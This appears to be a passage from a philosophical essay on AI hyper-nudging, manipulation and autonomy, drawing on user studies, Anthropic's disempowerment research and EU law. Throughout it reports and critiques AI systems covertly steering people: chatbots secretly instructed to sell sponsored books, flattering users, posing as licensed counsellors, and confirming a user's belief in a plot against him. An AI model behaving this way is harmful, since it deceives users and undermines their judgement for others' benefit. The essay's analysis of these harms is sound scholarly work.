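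The route suggestion passes every test because the company suggests the route for the same reason the driver would take it, which is that it is the fastest. That would change if the company sent her on a slower road to collect traffic data, as Google Maps has reportedly done to some drivers. She would see the same arrow, and the company would be relying on her belief that it marked the fastest route, so she would have good grounds to call this manipulation on any of the three accounts.

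### Manipulation that nobody planned

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention to influence someone covertly, but a learned policy can have covert effects that nobody intended. Carroll and colleagues describe how a recommender trained to hold people's attention might learn to draw them into a long video series. People who have watched ten episodes often carry on because they have already invested the time. The recommender could learn to do this even if its engineers had never thought of it.

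One response is to define intent so that software can have it. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this does not imply that the system has a mind, and does not excuse its designers. A more specific definition, which they take from Ashton, has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it.

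Even a simple bandit arguably meets these conditions. It chooses among several messages, estimates how likely each is to produce a purchase, records whether the customer buys, and receives a higher reward if they do. In this thin sense it intends the sale. But it doesn't follow that it intends to hide anything or to exploit a weakness, because it has no representation of either.

A definition that leaves out intent has a different problem, because it can count accidents as manipulation. If manipulation is any covert, harmful behaviour that a system has an incentive to perform, it includes a message that exploits someone's fears even if the system sent it while exploring at random. Researchers could separate accidents from steering by testing whether the system adapts. If a customer stops responding to guilt and the software switches to flattery, it is reliably steering him towards the sale.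 *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly focuses on "non-accidental" influence, which can include the influence of recommenders and generative AI.

In practice, it may be easier to look for the intention in the company. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate, as long as he has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. A shop that rewards its software for sales and never checks how the software makes them fits this description. Such recklessness is close to what Klenk calls indifference, and this view places the blame where Mills and Sætra place it in their restaurant example.

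If a company tests its system thoroughly and the system still finds a trick that nobody could have foreseen, customers have suffered something very like manipulation, but no one has been reckless. The company loses that excuse if it learns of the trick and leaves it running.

### Helpers with another loyalty

Most people trust a friend's advice more than a salesman's. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) defines the dilemma as a condition in which users trust AI agents that appear supportive but pursue goals at odds with the users' own. The harms he lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

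In these cases the influence itself may be visible. Someone who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy knows that the answer will affect her choice, and wants it to. But she doesn't know who is paying for the advice. This makes the influence covert in an important respect, because she would weigh the same answer differently if she knew that a mattress company had paid for it.

Such an adviser can steer people without lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. It also notes that software can produce warmth and confidence whether or not it is competent. Among people, a warm manner is at least weak evidence of goodwill, since most of us find it tiring to fake for long. A chatbot can keep it up with every customer, so its manner is no evidence of goodwill.

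*AI and My Values* (2026) warns that a system can mirror a person's values perfectly and still act against her interests. A good salesman does this when he learns that a customer cares about the environment and describes every car in terms of its emissions. In the study, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35% believed that it can have them.

Misplaced trust does not always involve manipulation. The doctors who followed planted errors in ChatGPT's advice trusted it too much, but ChatGPT's makers had not arranged the errors to profit from that trust. A company manipulates people when it encourages them to treat its product as being on their side and then uses that trust to serve someone else. Outsiders may struggle to tell the difference. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), similar interventions can differ morally depending on whose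 interests they serve and what the user understands, and current frameworks don't reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

### What users notice and mind

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about manipulative replies. Each participant read eleven short scenarios with two replies, one containing a manipulative pattern and one neutral. The researchers did not tell participants that the replies differed in this way, but asked each time whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

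| Pattern in the reply | Participants who recognised it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Promoting particular brands | 31 |
| Simulating emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Posing as a qualified professional | 29 |
| Padding the answer | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Concealing the sources of its training data | 15 |

Almost everyone spotted the brand promotion, whereas fewer than a quarter of the readers who dealt with the unlabelled persuasive bookseller reported any bias. The brand promotion was easy to spot because someone asked which colour of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot added night lights for sale with their prices. Participants could also compare the reply with a neutral one, and the interviewer's question invited suspicion. A reader who has asked for a book expects to hear about books, so promotion doesn't stand out.

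People often missed manipulation that resembled ordinary politeness. In one scenario, a user had stopped taking medication and the chatbot congratulated him on his spiritual courage. One participant found this heart-warming but felt deceived once she considered the neutral reply, which advised seeing a professional. Her reaction fits the hidden-influence account well, because the praise lost its appeal when she saw what it had left out.

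Other participants recognised a pattern and liked it anyway. One said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Only one of the 31 people who recognised the brand promotion preferred that reply, so users seem to mind being sold to more than being praised. They may be wrong to, because flattery can do more damage than an unwanted product link. Asking users whether they object will therefore not identify every harmful case.

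Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it produced dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. They apparently recognised the company's role more easily in the first case, although companies train the models that do both.

Shi and colleagues studied a small group of young, frequent users who were judging scripts, so the counts are weak evidence about the public. Still, an earlier study of chatbot advertising, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also suggests that people's objections depend on being prompted. Its participants mostly began to view the ads negatively after they were asked about them in the questionnaire. Then 53 named worse answers as a drawback of such advertising, 39 named biased sponsored answers and 26 named manipulation.

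### Where the accounts agree

A hyper-nudge is manipulative on every account if it hides whose goal it serves, works by getting around a person's judgement, and was selected only because it works. The secretly sold search position is a mild example. Susser and colleagues mention a much worse possibility. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If a system learned to show a girl diet products in the hour when she felt worst about herself, Susser, Sunstein and Klenk would all have grounds to condemn it.

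The accounts disagree about steering that is open but one-sided, such as the labelled sales pitch, and about truthful messages that software selects for their effect. Klenk's account is the strictest on both. It has an advantage for judging learning systems because it focuses on what the company rewards and what it lets the software say, which an auditor can check without proving that any particular customer was unaware. But it could classify harmless reminders as manipulation unless one also considers the limits that designers set.

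A navigation app that guides drivers to a destination they chose does not manipulate them on any of the accounts, as long as it really is looking for the best route. Even showing clearly that a system manipulates someone would not settle how it affects their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. Steering that manipulates nobody might still leave people less in charge of their own choices.

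## The argument that hyper-nudging undermines autonomy

Critics can object to hyper-nudging even where it manipulates nobody, because it may still leave people less in charge of their lives. Their argument has five steps:

1. A choice is autonomous if it rests on reasons the person can endorse and nobody else controls it.
2. Hyper-nudging reliably changes what people choose.
3. It does so in ways they cannot readily see, avoid or assess.
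4. So it makes their choices less autonomous.
5. Its benefits do not make up for this.

Simion (2025), in *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, defends a sweeping version of the argument. Simion believes that autonomy requires "reflective distance", the ability to question a desire, hold back an impulse and weigh reasons before acting, which takes time and some friction. Software that anticipates people's wishes and responds at once gives them less of both. Simion's examples include news feeds, satellite navigation and the language-learning app Duolingo, which sets the order and pace of a learner's lessons. But a textbook does that too, and someone who knows no Spanish can't plan a Spanish course. Simion also gives no measurements of how much reflection these systems displace. Whether the argument works depends on the details of each step, starting with what autonomy is.

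### Endorsing one's own desires

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin both explain autonomy in terms of endorsing one's own desires. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. A smoker who wishes she had no craving for cigarettes isn't governing herself when she lights one. For Dworkin, autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's desires and accept or reject them in light of one's higher values.

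In *A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants*, Carter (2022) uses these accounts to criticize well-meant nudges. For example, a notice designed to protect privacy may get a phone owner to hide her location even though she doesn't really care who sees it. She then acts on a desire the designer wanted her to have.

Yet much steering is compatible with endorsement. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, describes running in pouring rain while an app told him his times and encouraged him to beat his record. He used another app to block apps that distracted him from writing. If he wants to be someone who runs and finishes his chapters, both apps help him act on desires he endorses.

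To "endorse" a desire that moves you can mean several things. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, mentions wanting to have the desire, taking it to be a reason, and merely not being alienated from it. Someone who watches videos until one in the morning may not feel alienated from her wish for another video while she watches, but she would hardly call that wish a good reason to stay up. A company that points to its contented users has shown at most that they don't feel alienated from their desires.

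### Relationships and masters

*Relational* accounts say that a person's autonomy depends partly on how other people treat her. Parents, teachers and friends teach her to choose, and she needs enough standing among them to disagree. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the example of a woman who was brought up to believe that women should be subordinate to men, and who has thought about her life and approves of it. The example suggests that to be autonomous she must also be able to criticise the values behind her approval. On a relational account, she also needs people around her who would let her criticise them.

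In a conversation published by Persuasion, the political philosopher Philip Pettit describes a Roman image of a slave whose master is kindly and gullible. The slave can do almost anything he likes, but the Romans did not consider him free, because he still had a master. Pettit and others call this condition *domination*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that someone who can interfere with our choices compromises our freedom even without interfering. On this view, a company that has the power to steer its users threatens their freedom even if it never uses that power.

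Pettit's concern is with power that the people under it cannot check. The ability to harm someone is not enough to make a person their master. Any neighbour could slash our tyres, but the law restrains the neighbour, while a Roman master faced no such restraint. Whether hyper-nudging threatens autonomy therefore depends on whether users can control the company's power, for example by leaving.

Danaher thinks many small powers over a person can add up. He borrows the term *micro-domination* from Tom O'Shea, who used it for disabled people whose carers decide when they get up, eat or go out. Each decision is too minor to take to court, but together they shape the person's life. Danaher sees something similar when software helps to choose a person's route, her news and her next film. He cites Janet Vertesi, a researcher who tried to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. She could not use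 credit cards for anything related to the baby or mention the pregnancy on social media, and her precautions made her look like a possible criminal.

The comparison with carers seems strained when applied to film recommendations. A viewer who ignores a recommendation can watch something else, while a person who depends on a carer may have to stay in bed. Vertesi's experience shows how hard it is to escape tracking, but not that anyone controlled what she did. Danaher's worry applies more strongly to services that people can't easily do without.

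### A coach, an insurer and a feed

Suppose a woman hires a running coach. He learns that praise works on her before breakfast and teasing works in the evening, and he uses both. She may not notice each trick, but she wants him to get her running and would endorse being pushed. A good coach also builds her ability to train alone. He has some power over her, but she set the goal and can dismiss him. These accounts give little reason to object to his coaching, although he personalises his prompts and revises them as he learns. That would change if he began steering her towards running shoes that earned him a commission.

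Danaher gives the harder example of insurers that offer better deals to customers who let an app monitor their driving or health. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers cost it $400 a year and half cost $600, so it charges everyone $500. It then offers $400 to anyone whose app records careful driving. Most careful drivers accept, so the drivers left on the standard price are mostly the expensive ones, and that price rises to almost $600. A careful driver who refuses the app to protect her privacy now pays nearly $100 more than she did before the offer. Danaher says an offer can turn into a coercive threat in this way.

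Suppose an insurer charges a driver less if she uses its app. The lower price is an incentive, not a nudge, but it keeps her in an app that can nudge her all day. If she wants to drive carefully, she may endorse every prompt, so there is little wrong on an account of autonomy based on endorsement. But the insurer could later redefine careful driving or add prompts about her diet, and leaving would cost her money. An account based on domination explains why this power matters even while the prompts are sensible.

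The hardest case for endorsement is someone whose values the system has helped to form. A man might join a video app for its recipes and, over three years, be shown more and more videos about getting rich, until he judges himself and his friends by what they earn. He now welcomes each new suggestion. If endorsement by his present values is enough, he is as autonomous as anyone. *Freedom*, a post about Pettit's theory from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates the problem with a prisoner, who does not become free by learning to want only what the warden allows.

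We could require that a person also endorse their values by some higher value, but that value would then need endorsement too, and so on forever. *Disputing Autonomy (2008)* distinguishes two replies to this regress. On structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together. On procedural accounts, such as Dworkin's, it depends on how the person came to identify with those desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin later suggested that people need not actually identify with their motives, as long as they can change their preferences after uncoerced reflection.

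On a historical account, a person's autonomy also depends on how she came to have her values and desires. Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, distinguish the moment of decision from an earlier "exploration phase", in which a person forms the values and desires that she later decides by. They argue that illegitimate interference in either phase undermines her autonomy. They imagine someone raised from infancy in an isolated cult who has never encountered an idea that contradicts its teachings. Her decision to endorse those teachings can hardly count as autonomous, because she has had nothing to compare them with.

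But we all get some of our values from influences we didn't choose, such as our parents. Unlike the woman in the cult, the man with the video app presumably still has friends who dislike his new interest. His autonomy has probably not suffered much if he meets objections to his values, can take them seriously, and would keep those values even if he knew how he had acquired them. But if the app also hides whatever might make him doubt his values, his continued approval of them is only weak evidence that he is autonomous.

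### "No presentation is neutral"

Defenders of nudging point out that something has to come first in every list, so some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. If influence alone undermined autonomy, no choice would ever be autonomous. This is a good objection to the view that autonomy means freedom from all influence.

A company, like a school cafeteria, has to present its options in some order, but this does not answer a complaint about control, because the company doesn't have to choose the order for its effect on the customer. If a shop lists its books alphabetically, authors whose names begin with A may sell a few more copies, but nobody is steering the customer towards them.

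Refusing to steer isn't always better. Danaher imagines a film service that presents ten million titles in random order. Nobody would control the viewer's choice, but she might never manage to make one. The lack of a neutral arrangement doesn't excuse hyper-nudging, but critics can't assume that people made good choices before the software was introduced.

### "The effects are tiny"

Hyper-nudging systems vary in how reliably they change people's choices. The persuasive bookseller swayed many readers, but the hidden political arguments barely moved opinion, if at all, and the advantage of Google's learned exercise messages shrank within two months. A critic therefore has to show that a particular system changes people's choices before blaming it for taking control of them.

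Some small effects may accumulate over thousands of decisions, as one could reply, but others fade, and a person's apps don't all push in the same direction. For example, her grocery app may recommend biscuits while her fitness band prompts her to walk.

A better reply draws on Pettit's point about power. A company's power to steer people depends on what its system could do, and the system's present effects may understate this. The models in the bookseller experiment described sponsored books neutrally until the researchers told them to persuade, so a test of their ordinary behaviour would have missed how much influence the shop could gain by changing their instructions. But if a system would barely move anyone even when its operator tried hard, the operator doesn't have much power to steer people.

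Behaviour may also be the wrong thing to measure. Carter cites psychological research suggesting that even small nudges can make people feel less like the source of their own actions. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposes testing recommenders with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, an existing psychological questionnaire. It covers whether people's actions fit their values, whether they take an interest in their own experience, and how easily others control them. Designers could then train systems to respect autonomy, much as they already train them on people's ratings.

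Such a test could identify people who feel controlled. But the man who learned from his feed to care mostly about money might score very well, because his actions fit his values. A company that trained its system to raise these scores could also make users feel more autonomous without making them so.

### "People were always influenced"

Parents, preachers and advertisers influenced people long before recommender systems existed. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. In one experiment, for example, Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one they had told to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people have a friend who would judge them that way, and a sympathetic spouse might flatter them more than either chatbot did.

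Tappin gives a similar example about loneliness. In one experiment, people who talked for fifteen minutes to GPT-3, an early language model, became less lonely, and so did people who talked to an anonymous stranger. Those who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. The chatbot looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than the stranger. A chatbot's effect on autonomy also depends on what it is compared with. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of spending the evening with a domineering relative may be freer to make up her own mind.

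Given this objection, nobody can claim that hyper-nudging makes people less autonomous than they used to be until someone has made the comparison. But the objection doesn't excuse a company that could offer the same service without the steering. Suppose the persuasive bookselling chatbot is less pushy than a human salesman on commission. Customers may gain when it replaces him, but they would gain more if it had neutral instructions. Tappin notes that no comparison is right for every purpose. When judging a company's choice of instructions, the neutral version of its own product seems a fairer comparison than a pushy salesman.

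Danaher also considers whether algorithmic tools affect people in new ways. Their speed and reach seem to him the most distinctive feature, because people learned to resist influence that moved at a human pace. He is less persuaded that a few companies now hold too much power, since the Catholic Church once shaped Europeans' choices from birth to death, and most Europeans today have far more varied influences. The comparison is a useful correction to nostalgia, but showing that technology companies control people less than the medieval Church did is a weak defence of them.

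Danaher finds personalisation harder to judge. It could help people act on what they most want, or it could cater to the habits they like least in themselves. It may also divide people who could complain together if they all saw the same advertisement. When each sees a different one, they may not realise that they have a common grievance.

### "You can always refuse"

A nudge leaves every option open, so its defenders say the final choice still belongs to the person. *When History Overrides Intent (2026)* argues that having the final choice about whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over what that thing does. For example, someone may be free to reject an email that a chatbot drafted to her landlord, but that freedom doesn't protect her if she sends the email without noticing that it offers to pay for repairs.

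A person can refuse one suggestion without escaping the system, as Mills pointed out when he wrote that hypernudges "follow". But the claim that people can't readily see, avoid or assess the steering combines three complaints, and one can be true without the others. A driver who doesn't understand her navigation app can still switch it off, and she can roughly assess it by whether she arrives on time.

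By contrast, the readers in the book experiment could refuse any title without penalty, but most of them didn't notice the promotion and so had no particular reason to refuse. Even a reader who enjoyed a sponsored novel wouldn't know whether she would have preferred one that the chatbot criticized.

Assessment is perhaps the most important of the three, because a person who can check whether a system serves her interests will eventually have a reason to leave a bad one. Without that ability, the right to refuse is much less useful to her, even when refusing takes one click.

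### "Good guidance helps people reach their goals"

Sunstein has defended *choice engines*, AI tools that help people choose by making up for missing information and common biases. Someone buying a refrigerator may look only at the price because she has no time to work out ten years of electricity bills. A choice engine could calculate the full cost of each model, ask how much space she has and recommend three. She would be relying on software but would understand the choice better than before. Sunstein also warns that sellers could use such tools to exploit the same biases.

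Danaher's own account of autonomy helps explain why reliance can increase it. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz: enough rationality to pursue one's goals, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. He treats each as a matter of degree, so a tool can weaken one while strengthening another. The refrigerator buyer gives up a little independence and gains a clearer view of her options and a better means to her goal.

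On this account, hyper-nudging does not always reduce autonomy. Danaher suggests accepting more help when a goal is important and the options are confusing, and less when the goal is trivial. He also expects tools that follow a person's stated preferences to respect her autonomy better than tools that predict what she will want. A prediction based on her past clicks will tend to reproduce her habits, including those she is trying to break.

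Koralus wants AI to ask people questions instead of nudging them. He wants people to keep both *autonomy*, being the author of their own judgments, and *agency*, the ability to get things done in a complicated world. Questions suit someone deciding whether to change careers, but someone who just wants a refrigerator may find them more of a burden than a recommendation, and can reasonably ask for the recommendation.

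Some benefits have nothing to do with autonomy. A message that frightens a diabetic into taking his pill may save his sight, even if he would rather not have received the message. Whether such a benefit makes up for the interference depends on how much autonomy is worth. Danaher notes that some philosophers value freedom only because it makes people's lives go better, and they would see no loss here.

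Smith and de Villiers-Botha take a middle position. They allow interference with a person's autonomy if it protects others or serves that person's best interests, and if whoever interferes has a mandate from society and is accountable to it. A public health service might meet both conditions, but a shop that claims buying more makes its customers happier would meet neither, because its profits don't benefit them and society hasn't given it a mandate to improve their lives.

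### When people hand over their judgement

All these objections concern single choices. A person can make one bad choice under someone's influence and still be able to choose well the next time. A system that weakened her ability to choose would do more lasting damage, and it could do so without steering her towards any particular option.

The largest study of how AI might affect this ability is the analysis by Sharma and colleagues of conversations with Claude, which covered one week of December 2025. They group the harms they looked for under the name *situational disempowerment*. They could rarely observe these harms directly, so they mostly measured the *potential* for them. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate frequencies:

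| What might happen | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forms false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user adopts the chatbot's value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user hands over personal decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases include a chatbot confirming a user's belief in a plot against him. Moderate ones include a user regularly asking it "what should I do". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues point out that even rare problems affect many people. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day at these rates, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

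A language model made these judgments, and Sharma and colleagues compared them with human ratings. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the two count as agreeing even if one rates a conversation mild and the other rates it moderate. The frequencies are better treated as rough magnitudes than as exact counts.

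Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found evidence that people had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. People who showed regret tended to rate the conversation poorly, but those who had acted on false beliefs still rated theirs well, so poor ratings won't identify everyone who was harmed.

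Little of this is hyper-nudging. People asked Claude what to do and it told them, but Anthropic stresses that it was not pushing them in a certain direction. The study is evidence that people sometimes stop judging for themselves, but not that a company took control of them. Both could happen if a company trained its chatbot on user approval, because users liked the risky conversations more than usual.

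Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, since the kinds of people who send ratings may also have changed. Findings from a later project on ordinary use are more reassuring. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. In over half the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. These findings are compatible, since people can set the direction of a task and still leave the work to Claude.

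### Dependence and lost skill

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking such things as whether to shower or eat first. The study can't show that Claude made them dependent, since people who already find every decision overwhelming have more reason to ask. For a while, the answers may help them get through the day.

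Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, distinguish *passive* over-reliance, which comes from overconfidence or weariness, from *forced* over-reliance, in which people need a system to avoid being shut out of something. Advice to think for oneself might help a person who trusts a chatbot too much, but it won't help a driver who can't afford insurance without the app.

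Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on satellite navigation may no longer be able to steer by the stars, but they can still decide where to go. The loss matters for autonomy if a person needs the skill to see her situation accurately, work out what she values or act on those values. Some users asked Claude to write their side of an entire courtship, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Someone who does this for years may get less practice at finding out what she feels and saying it, and software can't easily do that for her.

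Danaher doubts that such tools could destroy people's basic ability to plan, because using them requires having goals. This is plausible for adults who learned to manage without the tools, but how their habits will develop is less certain. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve (2026)*, a survey of what people want AI agents to do for them, notes that only studies over time can show whether people keep the same limits on AI's authority after good or bad experiences with it.

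### Children

Danaher's reassurance doesn't apply to people who are still forming their goals. Smith and de Villiers-Botha argue that children are especially vulnerable in the exploration phase, because the desires and values they form then will affect their decisions for the rest of their lives. Children also reveal more about themselves and find it harder to recognise or escape steering.

Their most striking example is Hello Barbie, a talking doll that went on sale in 2015 and has since been discontinued. In one game, a child said which shop each member of her family would like to run in an imaginary town. If she chose the pet shop for her father, the doll asked about his favourite animals. It used her answers in later conversations to strengthen her bond with it and encourage her to want more Barbie products. The doll's replies were written in advance, so it was much cruder than a present-day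 chatbot.

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children (2023)* points out that a learning system can develop nudges that nobody designed. A toymaker therefore can't show that a newer product is harmless just by showing that nobody designed it to exploit children.

Smith and de Villiers-Botha conclude that society should prohibit most hypernudging of children. They would allow it only where the child clearly benefits and an accountable party with a mandate, such as a parent, is responsible for it. They would not let a company nudge a child towards help on its own authority, even if its software detected signs of depression.

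Their case rests more on children's vulnerability than on measured effects, and it is uncertain how well some of their examples work, such as political campaigns aimed at young people. But the argument justifies caution even if the effects aren't large, because a child can't defend an app's influence as an adult can. An adult who likes how an app has changed her can compare herself with who she was before, while a child has much less to compare. The rule still allows useful software. A teacher could choose a reading app that adapts its prompts to each pupil, as long as she can see what it does, because an accountable adult would then be using it for the child's benefit. The same app would break the rule if it learned to keep children playing after they had stopped learning.

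### One adviser for millions

Steering can also affect a society in ways that no single user would notice. Varshney describes how a recommender may show each person something new to her while showing everyone the same new thing. The population's taste then narrows even though each person's own taste broadens. It would be odd to say that any one of these people has become less autonomous.

Something similar applies to biased advice. Suppose a thousand advisers have equally large audiences, and each pushes its audience's opinion by 5 points in a direction decided by a coin toss. Most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical net shift in the whole population is only

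$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.16 \text{ points}$$

If one system advises everyone and pushes each person 5 points in the same direction, the whole population moves by 5 points. Each listener is influenced exactly as much as they would be by a separate adviser who pushed them equally far. The difference is the power held by whoever controls the single system, so this is chiefly a problem for collective self-government. Pettit's account fits it better than one based on endorsement, because people could approve of every piece of advice and still have let one company decide an election.

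### The version that survives

The argument fails as a judgement on hyper-nudging in general, because it implies that the refrigerator adviser undermines autonomy just as the persuasive bookseller does. The adviser helps the customer compare products by her own standards, whereas the bookseller leads her away from them.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. Hyper-nudging reduces a person's autonomy when it changes her choices to serve a goal she doesn't share, and she can't easily discover this or get the same service without the nudging. The hidden bookseller meets these conditions. A coach who follows his client's goals and a route app that looks for the fastest road do not. The insurer's app may not meet them today if its prompts only help people drive as they wish to.

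Two concerns remain. First, a company could change its system's goal overnight, in an update that no user would notice. This unchecked power threatens people who can't easily leave, even if the company has not yet used it. Second, anything that weakens people's ability to choose deserves stricter limits than a push towards one product, especially when it reaches children. Both objections depend less on how often people refuse a suggestion than on who can change the system's goal.

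## Consent, disclosure, law and design as remedies

The usual remedies for steering like the hidden bookseller's each address a different part of the autonomy argument. Consent would make the steering something the customer has chosen, disclosure would let her see it, and an off switch would let her avoid it. An audit would let someone else assess it for her. Legal limits, and rules that developers write for their own models, restrict what the company may do to her.

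### Agreeing to let someone steer

If a person has agreed to let a company steer her, it is harder to say that the company has taken control of her choice. But Yeung thinks the usual click on "I accept" does nothing to legitimise hyper-nudging. Most people neither read nor understand the policies they accept, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading them all would take one person 244 hours a year, or forty minutes a day. Even a diligent reader would struggle to judge the risk, because she deals with hundreds of companies and the harm often comes from combining many small disclosures that each looked harmless.

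A notice that explains everything is too long for people to follow, but shortening it removes information they need. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar, calls this the "transparency paradox". The request for consent is also a form of choice architecture. People are often unsure how much they care about privacy, so they take their cue from the default setting or from what others do. A company can therefore design the request to steer people into accepting its nudges.

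Learning systems also make it hard to consent in advance. Data protection rules generally require a company to state its purpose when it collects data, but much of the value of large data sets lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a woman accepts a shop's terms in January, and by June its software has found that she buys more when the shop writes to her late on a Sunday. She could not have agreed in January to the shop using this pattern, because the shop did not yet know about it.

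Yeung also distinguishes consent to the use of one's data from consent to deception. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier food is more prominent so that customers will be more likely to choose it. The sign may address the objection to hidden influence, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. Yeung expects it to make the nudge less effective, but several experiments have found that nudges still influence people who know about them. If so, the cafeteria has little excuse for omitting the sign.

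Yeung's harder example is a social network that favours certain politicians. A notice that the news feed is designed "to foster Facebook's success as a commercial enterprise" would be far too vague to cover this, but a notice that the feed encourages users to favour Facebook's preferred candidates would be specific enough. Someone who read the second notice and kept using the service might be giving what Yeung calls "second order consent", agreeing in advance to a kind of influence without seeing each instance. Yeung still doubts that this would work in practice, because people don't read notices and find such services hard to give up. Elections raise a further difficulty, because a user's vote also affects neighbours who have not agreed to the influence.

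People can still knowingly choose to be steered. A man with diabetes who signs up for reminders doesn't need to know which messages the software will send him, because he has agreed to the goal of taking his medicine and to a general method of reaching it. A client of a running coach does the same. He does need to know the goal, who pays for the service and how to leave it, and these can stay fixed while the specific methods change. The objection that the system keeps changing therefore applies mainly to changes of goal, and a company can ask for consent again before it makes one.

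This kind of consent is not much use to the bookseller. An honest request would be something like "May this assistant try to sell you books that publishers pay us to promote?" Some customers might agree in exchange for a discount. I doubt many would agree for nothing, which is presumably why a shop would rather put the request in its terms and conditions.

### Telling people what is going on

Disclosure is meant to help people who can't see that they are being steered. In the book experiment, however, most readers still chose a sponsored book even when shown "Sponsored" labels and a warning, and the small drop in that share could have been due to chance.

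One likely reason is that a label identifies who paid without showing what the payment changed. A reader who sees that one novel is sponsored still doesn't know that the chatbot called a rival novel slow and uneven for the same reason. A more useful notice would appear in the answer itself. It could state, for example, that the shop has instructed the assistant to promote this book and that two unsponsored books fit her request equally well. The experiment did not test such a notice, and sellers would have good reason to resist it.

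Disclosure may do more good when it reaches someone other than the customer. The customer sees only one conversation, which looks reasonable, but a journalist with the model's instructions and a thousand conversations could spot a pattern of steering in an afternoon. Companies usually treat such material as a trade secret, as Yeung points out, so the law would probably have to require this kind of disclosure.

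### What European law already bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
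3. This causes someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first draft was narrower in some ways. According to the 2021 passage quoted in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, it banned only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. The adopted text also bans deceptive techniques, and a serious financial loss can now count as harm.

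Even so, most hyper-nudges fall outside it. The route suggestion and the health reminder aren't deceptive. The bookseller secretly instructed to persuade does use a deceptive technique, and it changed many readers' choices, but a reader who ends up with her second choice of novel has not suffered significant harm. An AI system that secretly steered doctors towards opioids for a drug company's benefit would probably meet every condition.

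Requiring significant harm makes sense for a ban that allows no excuses, but it means the Act does not address the complaint about autonomy, since a company can control someone's choices without making her much worse off. The third condition is hard to prove, because a comparison of two groups can show that a system changed what hundreds of people chose, but it rarely shows which of them would have chosen otherwise.

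Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The ban applies even without significant harm. But as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, it applies only to platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform in this sense, so Article 25 doesn't apply to its chatbot.

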